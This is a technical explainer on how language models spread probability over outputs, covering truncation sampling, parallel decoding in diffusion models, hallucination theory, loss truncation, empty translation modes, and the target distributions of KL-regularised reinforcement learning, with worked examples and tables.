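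Finlayson and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens whose model probability is below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. But truncation can also remove good tokens. Hewitt and colleagues point out that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so nucleus sampling at 0.95 can never produce "My name was". Their method lowers its probability threshold when many continuations are plausible, and human judges found its long documents more plausible than those from earlier methods.

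All these methods reduce coverage somewhat after training, one token at a time, so they can't remove a false combination of tokens that are each likely on their own.

### Two dates

Suppose the right answer is 3 May or 9 July, with equal probability. A model that predicts the day and the month independently gives each day and each month a probability of one half. It therefore gives 3 May, 9 July, 3 July and 9 May a probability of one quarter each, and half its answers are false. A model that predicts the month given the day avoids this error, because the day determines the month.

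| Model | False answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and month independent | 50% | 0.69 | infinite |
| Always 3 May | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
| Month predicted from the day | 0% | 0 | 0 |

As in Minka's example with two variables, among models that treat day and month as independent, the first row is the optimum under forward KL, and the second ties with "always 9 July" as the optimum under reverse KL. Lowering the temperature doesn't help the first model, because neither day is more likely than the other. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 doesn't help either.

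Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they generate one token at a time, each conditioned on all the earlier ones. They can therefore represent the link between day and month, but a change in training can remove it. Scheduled sampling, a method meant to help models recover from their own mistakes, replaces some of the real earlier tokens with the model's own samples but still trains the model to predict the real next token. If it always replaces the day, the model receives "3" or "9" at random, and the correct month is May half the time whichever day it receives. The best prediction is then an even split between the two months, so the model again generates all four dates. Huszár proves that scheduled sampling is improper for this reason. When it replaces only some of the tokens, the optimum lies between the true distribution and one in which day and month are independent.

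### Filling in several words at once

Autoregressive generation is slow because it produces tokens one at a time. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury et al., 2017) introduced a model that produces all the words of a translation at once. German has several ways to say "thank you", including "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank". If a model chooses each word independently and can produce both phrases, it can also produce "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön".

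Gu and colleagues reduced these mixtures in two main ways. Their model first predicted how many German words each English word should produce, which gave all the positions a shared plan. They also replaced the human translations in the training data with the output of an autoregressive model, which always translates a given sentence in the same way. This removed most of the alternative translations from the training data, although the model itself remained as restricted as before. After further fine-tuning, the best version scored only 2.0 points below the autoregressive model on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

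Diffusion language models work between these two extremes. Most start with a text made entirely of blanks and fill in several at each step. The new tokens depend on those already in place, but the model draws them independently of one another. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, give the example of a model that could write "New York" or "Mexico City" and instead writes "New City". If a model fills in a whole text $y$ in one step, its forward KL is at least

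$$\sum_i H(y_i)-H(y)$$

where $H(y_i)$ is the entropy of the token at position $i$. For the two dates this is $2\log 2-\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, as in the table. Taking more steps can lower the bound, and it reaches zero when the model fills in one token at a time.

One of their tests is to shuffle a list. Any order is acceptable, but each item must appear exactly once. Their formulas give the success rate of a model whose predictions for each position are perfect:

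| Items in the list | One at a time | Two at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 38% | 9% |
| 6 | 100% | 31% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% | 0.04% |

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on this task, and its accuracy was lower on longer lists, as the formulas predict.

Two other tasks help to separate the effect of predicting tokens independently from ordinary lack of skill. The first is to replace the item at a given position, so the input determines every output token. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA succeeded less than half the time, and filling in more tokens per step made little difference. After fine-tuning, it was nearly always right, even in parallel. The second task is to replace one item chosen at random, which requires the model to coordinate its choices across positions. LLaDA did this almost perfectly one token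 at a time but much worse in parallel, and fine-tuning did not fix that.

The same pattern appears in more realistic use. LLaDA's grammar was nearly perfect when it generated one token at a time but deteriorated when it generated tokens in parallel, most of all when it had to build a sentence from unrelated words. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, could reverse lists of up to 20 names almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling them dropped sharply as the lists grew. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing.

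Many decoders now vary the number of tokens they fill in per step. A common rule fills in every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, or just the most probable one if none does. Any threshold above one half solves the two-dates problem, because the decoder fills in one part of the date and then predicts the other from it. The rule can still fail when every position has a token above the threshold. If the task is to replace one random item out of ten, each item has a 90% chance of staying, so a decoder with a threshold of 0.8 that takes the most probable token at each position returns the list unchanged. Kang and colleagues found that carefully chosen thresholds gave a better balance of speed and quality than a fixed number of tokens per step, but no decoding method was best on every task.

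*Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) also found that accuracy fell as a model sampled more tokens at once, and proposed another way to vary the number of tokens. *DAPD* (2026) uses the model's attention, which links positions in the text, to choose tokens that depend little on each other.

### Does coverage cause false facts?

Language models also *hallucinate*, meaning they make fluent statements that are false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these errors to maximum likelihood. In its account, missing knowledge matters as much as forward KL's tendency to cover the gaps between true statements.

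Their main example is birthdays, which can't be predicted from a name. Suppose the birthdays in the training data are all correct, but one person's is missing. If texts about similar people usually give a date, a model has a lower expected log loss when it spreads probability over all 365 dates than when it rules any of them out. Nearly all the dates it then generates for this person are wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how often this happens. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, the share of examples that occur exactly once is roughly the probability that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a *base model*, meaning one that has had no fine-tuning, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More precisely, Kalai and colleagues prove that with probability at least 99%,

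$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that are one-offs, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $s=0.2$ and $\delta=0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

Coverage matters through $\delta$, which compares how often the model's outputs and real texts fall among the texts to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the log loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled together, so $\delta$ is zero when the loss is at a minimum if the model can make that adjustment. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its log loss is infinite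 because it gives zero probability to the dates in real texts. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

Coverage alone isn't enough to cause the errors, because a model that matched the true distribution exactly would cover every birthday and get none wrong. Reverse KL wouldn't supply the missing facts either, because computing it requires knowing which dates are false.

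*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of the 2024 version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala. In that version, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version divides outputs into valid ones and errors.

Some errors come from the limits of the model rather than from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so the word "She" can't make "her mind" more likely than "his mind". If sentences about men and women are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, for much the same reason as the model that predicts the day and month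 independently.

Developers usually fine-tune base models, often with reinforcement learning, so the finished model no longer minimises log loss on its original data, but it still hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. This grading is the 0-1 loss again, so the best strategy is always to give the most likely answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit.

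"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The evidence for this part of the argument is the scoring arithmetic and a survey of benchmarks, which is weaker than an experiment that trained models under grading with and without this penalty.

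### Dropping the hardest examples

Training data can also contain claims that the input doesn't support, and a model that fits such data perfectly will generate unsupported claims too. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, examined 300 examples from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs short news passages with headlines. In 35% of them, the headline included a fact that wasn't in the passage, such as the day of the week.

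The unsupported headlines were also harder to predict, with an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Kang and Hashimoto therefore trained a model normally at first, then skipped the examples with the highest losses, a method they call *loss truncation*. This reduces the penalty for incomplete coverage, because headlines to which the model assigns very low probability no longer affect training.

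They prove that if a fraction $c$ of the data is dropped, the log loss on the rest limits the total variation distance between the model and the original data. This distance determines how well an ideal judge could tell the two apart. The upper bound on the squared distance includes the term $2c+c^2$. In the main experiment $c$ was 0.6, which makes this term 1.56. Because the distance can never exceed 1, the proof guarantees nothing there, and the support for the method is experimental.

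| Training and sampling | Quality | Diversity | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct sampling | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Ordinary, beam search | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, direct sampling | 0.70 | 0.88 | not reported |
| Loss truncation, likeliest tenth of samples | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |

Beam search builds a text while keeping only a few of the most probable partial versions. Kang and Hashimoto computed quality and diversity scores from human ratings and model probabilities, and crowd workers rated factual accuracy. With direct sampling, loss truncation improved quality but modestly reduced diversity, perhaps because it also dropped some unusual but valid headlines.

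The high factual score came from a version that also kept only the most likely tenth of its samples, which removed most of the diversity. Loss truncation probably contributed to the score, because this version beat beam search on an ordinary model, whose output was about equally repetitive. It also beat the human headlines, which scored 3.63, but many of those contained unsupported facts.

### When the likeliest text is empty

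Restricting a model to its likelier outputs improved accuracy. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested the extreme case in machine translation, where the model always gives its single likeliest output. Adding a word to a translation can only lower its probability, so the search program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This let it find the model's likeliest German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences.

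The model's most likely translation, its mode, was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the mode, had a BLEU score of 2.1, compared with 30.3 for beam search, which kept ten partial translations at each step. Beam search did better only because it failed to find the mode. A larger model's mode was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the practice of choosing the mode. They sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence from models for several language pairs. Depending on the pair, 3% to 33% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had only 1.2 on average. For many sentences all 1,000 samples were different, so an output with a probability of about one in a thousand could still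 be the most likely. The samples were close in length to human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter ones.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Suppose a paper has $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data is split evenly among ten bad outputs, such as an empty page. The model then gives each good abstract probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad output probability $\varepsilon/10$. The bad outputs are more likely than the good ones once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $8\times10^{-30}$. With only 20 good abstracts, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed one third.

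The mode should therefore be worst for open-ended tasks, and the evidence supports this. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, which usually has few right answers, using the same network design for both. In grammar correction, the most likely output had 40% of the probability on average, and searching more thoroughly did not make the results worse.

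Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode, or most likely output, was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a base model, but for only 16% and 7.7% with two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Most of the base model's non-empty modes were answers to factual questions with a single right answer. When the researchers fixed the length of a translation in advance, the most likely translation was nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient, but they could search only translations of up to 12 tokens.

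Sampling is vulnerable to a different kind of noise. If each word of a 100-word story has an independent one-in-ten chance of being misspelt, a perfect model's samples contain ten misspellings on average. Only about one sample in 38,000 has none, even though the most likely story is free of them.

Choosing the mode minimises the 0-1 loss on whole texts, which gives no credit for a nearly correct text. Eikema and Aziz gave partial credit by sampling 30 translations and choosing the one with the highest average similarity to the others, which is almost never an empty translation. On Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, this method scored 26.0 on a measure of translation quality, compared with 24.3 for beam search. For German, where the models had far more training data, beam search scored 37.1 and the sampling method 34.4.

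## The distribution that KL-regularised reinforcement learning aims at

A language model trained by maximum likelihood imitates both good and bad training texts. Developers usually then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more probable if they score highly with a reward model or with a program that checks answers. Most versions also penalise the model for moving away from the *reference model*, usually the model as it was when fine-tuning began. Maximising the score with this penalty is equivalent to fitting a target distribution that has a simple formula.

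### Reward without a penalty

Let $q$ be the model's distribution over responses to a given prompt, and $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$. If training maximises only the expected reward, the optimal $q$ puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on any mixture of responses that tie for it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. The collapsed distribution is the optimum, so neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent it. Collapse is a problem because developers seldom want a model that gives only the single best response. Korbak and colleagues concede that one response may be enough for translation, but argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

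The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

Here $q_0$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving away from it.

### Deriving the target

The penalty is also an average over the model's samples, so both terms fit under one expectation:

$$J(q)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

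The denominator is positive but doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ turns it into a distribution,

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the model, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising reverse KL to $p_\beta$. If the model can represent any distribution, the only optimum is $p_\beta$, the reference distribution with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

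Suppose a question has two correct answers. The reference model gives one probability 0.30 and the other 0.02, and the remaining 0.68 goes to wrong answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight $e^{10}$ multiplies the probability of each correct answer by about 22,000 before normalisation. The target distribution then gives probability 0.937 to the more common correct answer, 0.062 to the rarer one and 0.0001 to all wrong answers combined.

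| Model | Mean reward | KL from reference | KL from target | Objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.32 | 0 | 5.66 | 0.320 |
| Target | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.886 |
| Always the commoner answer | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.880 |
| Each correct answer half the time | 1.00 | 1.86 | 0.73 | 0.814 |
| Always the rarer answer | 1.00 | 3.91 | 2.77 | 0.609 |

A model that no longer gives the rarer answer scores only 0.006 below the optimum. It scores higher than a model that gives both answers equally often, because an even split is further from the reference model and so has a larger penalty.

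The two KL columns are easy to confuse because both divergences have the model as their first argument. Developers write the penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$, into the objective, and it is zero only if fine-tuning changes nothing. Training minimises the divergence from the target, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$, which follows from the reward and the penalty together. Korbak and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two.

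Lambert derives the same identity and concludes that reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, while supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL, is mode-covering. But a model that minimises reverse KL has to drop modes only if it can't represent the target. If it can, the optimum is as varied as the target.

### The target as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood of the evidence, and the target as the posterior. If $\beta=1$ and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is that probability, and the target is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

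This view separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it, so a model can perform poorly because the target is wrong or because training failed to match it. In the example with two correct answers, a program could get almost exactly the target without any training by sampling from the reference model and discarding wrong answers, which would take about three samples per accepted answer. Fine-tuning is more useful when correct answers are so rare that this sampling takes too long.

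Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-regularised reinforcement learning works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without the KL penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that match a target by minimising forward KL work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the theory gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why reward has been observed to grow during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model.

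*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on AI safety, adopts the Bayesian reading but adds that using an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. The formula describes the optimum, and a run that stops early may be far from it.

### The ratio between two answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to work out how varied the target is. In the ratio of two responses, $Z$ cancels:

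$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)}=\log\frac{q_0(y_1)}{q_0(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the example, the more common correct answer is 15 times as probable as the rarer one both before and after fine-tuning. A smaller $\beta$ removes more of the wrong answers but doesn't make the rarer correct answer more probable relative to the more common one. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ideal update with 0-or-1 rewards also preserves these proportions, although sampling noise erodes them in real training.

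If two responses have different rewards, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the reference model assigns both responses equal probability. With $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

Learned reward models nearly always give two responses different rewards. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split among raters, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards differed by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the two responses have equal reference probabilities, the ratio of their target probabilities is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. This reproduces the raters' 60–40 split at $\beta=1$, but at $\beta=0.1$ it makes the preferred response about 58 times as probable as the other.

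When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which matters more. Suppose the rarer correct answer has a reward of 1.0, and the more common one, which is 15 times as probable under the reference, has a reward of 0.9. The two are equally probable under the target distribution when $\beta=0.1/\log 15$, or about 0.037.

| $\beta$ | Commoner answer (reward 0.9) | Rarer answer (reward 1.0) | Wrong answers |
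|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 3.7% | 46.2% |
| 0.1 | 84.6% | 15.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 67.0% | 33.0% | almost 0 |
| 0.037 | about 50% | about 50% | almost 0 |
| 0.02 | 9.2% | 90.8% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.07% | 99.93% | almost 0 |

Both correct answers have a substantial share of the probability only over a narrow range of $\beta$. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues used the rewards and reference probabilities to predict that the more probable of two peaks would switch at $\beta\approx 0.132$. As predicted, the trained distribution put more probability on one peak at $\beta=0.15$ and on the other at $\beta=0.10$.

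*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee holds but is very weak. At $\beta=0.001$, the more common answer in the table would have a probability below $10^{-42}$, too low for any user ever to see it.

### Is the objective designed to collapse?

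GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings specify a narrow target, so successful training can reduce a model's diversity. The arithmetic supports this when rewards are unequal and $\beta$ is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected reward, and the KL term only opposes that pressure.

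When rewards are equal, whether the target has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, neither the 15-to-1 target nor the reference model is multimodal. But the target has lost none of the reference model's variety among correct answers, and it would be an even split if the reference model had given each answer a probability of 0.16. In this case, the imbalance comes from the reference model and the objective preserves it. The version published at the ICLR conference, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), keeps the strong claim but narrows the title to generative modelling.

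*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a related result for whole strategies, such as different ways to solve a maths problem. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by a large enough multiple of $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best one. The theorem gives each strategy a single reward, and the effect is weaker when each response is scored as right or wrong. Suppose two strategies are equally common in the reference model, and one is right 90% of the time while the other is always right. If the strategies have rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 and $\beta=0.01$, the better one gets over 99.99% of the probability. If each response instead earns 1 or 0, the optimum mostly removes the weaker strategy's wrong responses and keeps its right ones, so the split is about 47 to 53.

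An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, does change the ratio between equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a bonus of strength $\eta$ the target is proportional to

$$q_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The exponent on $q_0$ flattens the reference distribution. With $\eta=\beta$, the 15-to-1 ratio becomes $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9 to 1. But the exponent also flattens the distribution over wrong answers, which raises the share of those that were very unlikely under the reference model.

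### A penalty in the other direction

Because forward KL is often described as mode-covering, some researchers use $\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q)$ as the penalty instead. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) follows the usual contrast, describing the forward penalty as mode-covering and the reverse penalty as mode-seeking.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum under the forward penalty and find a different family of distributions. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't change the objective, so $r(y)+\beta\,q_0(y)/q(y)$ must have the same value $\Lambda$ for every response. Rearranging gives

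$$q(y)=\frac{\beta\,q_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

Under the forward penalty, responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as in the reference model. In the example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$, the more common correct answer has probability 0.876 and the rarer one 0.058, which keeps their 15-to-1 ratio. Wrong answers have a total probability of 0.066, far more than under the reverse penalty at the same $\beta$.

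With rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, the optimum starts to favour the rarer answer when $\beta$ falls below about 0.16, instead of 0.037. At $\beta=0.01$, the rarer answer has 96.3% of the probability, the more common one 3.0% and wrong answers 0.7%. This optimum is also narrow, but it narrows more slowly as $\beta$ falls, because the more common answer's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ rather than exponentially. The same $\beta$ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so these figures compare the shapes of the two optima, not their quality.

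Training with a forward penalty doesn't minimise forward KL to any fixed target either. The gradient of forward KL to a target $h$ depends on the model only through the ratio $h(y)/q(y)$. The penalty has this form, with $h=q_0$, but the expected reward is an average over the model's own samples. For the combined gradient to have this form, $h$ would have to contain a term $r(y)\,q(y)$, so the target would change whenever the model did. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore warn against applying the intuition that forward KL is mode-covering to this objective.

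Minimising the forward KL to $p_\beta$ would mean training by maximum likelihood on samples from $p_\beta$. Methods that generate many responses, keep the best and fine-tune on those can be seen as approximating this.

Developers may be using the forward penalty without knowing it. A popular low-variance estimate of the reverse penalty averages $q_0/q-1-\log(q_0/q)$ over the model's samples. Its expected value is correct, but differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives the gradient of the forward penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q)$. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the resulting regularisation incidental and find that it doesn't behave well in general, especially when the model is far from the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues give GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as a possible example of this accidental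 switch.

### Adjusting the reward to change the target

If the target is too narrow, developers can specify a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by changing the reward, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch of responses, the program finds those that score at least a threshold $\tau$ and picks the one that the reference model considers most probable. This response, $z$, is the anchor. Every response $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

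$$r(z)+\beta\,\bigl(\log q_0(z)-\log q_0(y)\bigr)$$

and responses below the threshold keep their own.

The extra reward cancels the reference model's preference exactly. In the example with 0-or-1 rewards and $\beta=0.1$, the rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to $1+0.1\log 15$, or about 1.27, and the target becomes an even split between the correct answers. With $\beta=0.001$, a rise of only 0.003 has the same effect.

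The new target gives equal probability to every individual response above the threshold. If one answer has 100 correct wordings and another has one, the first gets 100 times the probability. The reference model also no longer influences style among these responses. For long texts, correct but clumsy responses probably far outnumber fluent ones, so an exact optimum could consist mostly of clumsy text. Training avoids this extreme because it samples only responses that the current model already produces. Differences in reward above the threshold no longer affect the target either, so the method depends on setting the threshold well.

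GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, whichever number the model picked. With unadjusted rewards, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number across a range of $\beta$ values. Many of the runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

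The unadjusted runs collapsed more than the theory predicts. The two answers had equal rewards, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every $\beta$. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model favoured, but some settled on the other answer. A single target can't explain why runs ended at different answers, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse. MARA's success shows that changing the reward can counteract the collapse, but it doesn't show that the original target caused all of it.

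The next test used open-ended requests, with no program to check the answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model, then used a different reward model to score it on new prompts. They generated ten responses to each prompt and estimated how many were meaningfully different.

| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct responses out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
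| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward and 0.25 for distinct responses, so the reverse-penalty version's gain in variety could be noise. The forward-penalty version did clearly better on reward and probably better on variety. GX-Chen and colleagues don't report an unadjusted run labelled as using the forward penalty, so part of that version's advantage may come from the penalty. No trained model matched the starting model's semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the responses' meanings are.

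In drug discovery, a chemical language model writes molecules as strings of characters, and a simulation scores properties such as how well each molecule binds to a protein and whether chemists could make it. Each simulation takes a lot of computation, so the goal is to find many different good molecules within a fixed number of evaluations, here 10,000. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a leading method.

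| Task and score required | REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis route, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
| Any synthesis route, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Amide reactions only, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Amide reactions only, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

These gains of 4% to 12% are modest, and several are about as large as the variation between the five runs of each method. They also depend on a setting that controls the weight of the reward. When GX-Chen and colleagues doubled that setting, REINVENT alone found more molecules on the amide task at both scores. The additional molecules did not increase structural variety either, and on the first row, a count of clearly different structures fell from 67 to 59.

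Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, multiply the penalty's reference distribution $q_0$ by a guide function $g$ instead of changing the reward. The target becomes proportional to $g(y)\,q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Adding $\beta\log g(y)$ to the reward gives the same target, so MARA is a special case in which $g$ cancels the differences in $q_0$ among good responses. The guide functions in *SAGE* don't use the reward. One favours unlikely words, and another favours points where the model gives several continuations similar probabilities, which often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. Lee and colleagues report better results on mathematics problems, both for a single attempt and for the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right.

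They argue against the simpler alternatives, saying that dropping the penalty lets the model exploit flaws in the reward and that a forward penalty moves probability to responses that earn no reward. The second objection fits the worked example, where the forward penalty left 6.6% of the probability on wrong answers.

### Binary rewards and the filtered model

When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, expected reward is the probability of being correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that reward alone then doesn't distinguish between distributions that are always correct. For example, a model that always repeats one right answer and a model that varies among all the right answers both have an expected reward of 1.

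Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie. Let $A$ be the reference model's probability of being correct, and let $p_*$ be the reference model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. For any $q$ that is always correct, $q_0(y)=A\,p_*(y)$ wherever $q$ has probability, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_*)+\log\frac1A$$

The penalty is therefore smallest when $q=p_*$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target $p_\beta$ approaches $p_*$, which in the example gives the two correct answers probabilities 0.9375 and 0.0625. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, however, every mixture of correct answers is tied. The advantage of $p_*$ over other correct distributions shrinks along with $\beta$. In the example, $p_*$ scores higher than a model that always gives the more common answer by 0.0065 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 0.000065 at $\beta=0.001$.

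Dymetman suggests choosing the target's accuracy $\mu$ instead of $\beta$, since the two determine each other:

$$\frac1\beta=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-A}{A}$$

For the target distribution to be right 90% of the time, $\beta$ should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Even if the reference model were right only once in a million attempts, a $\beta$ of about 0.06 would be enough. A $\beta$ of 0.001 is therefore far smaller than 90% accuracy requires, even on very hard questions.

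### When the model can't match the target

A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some reference models and some simple checking rules, no autoregressive model can match the filtered model. A model can easily learn to repeat one correct response, because it only has to learn one next token at each step. When $\beta$ is small, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman therefore expects training to push a restricted model towards a few correct responses, but presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

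The illustration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. In the restricted model, the last symbol can depend on the middle symbol but not on the first. Dymetman computed the objective exactly and maximised it by gradient ascent, starting from the reference model.

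| $\beta$ | Sequences that the trained model produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

The six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 have a total probability of about 49% under the filtered model and close to zero under the trained model.

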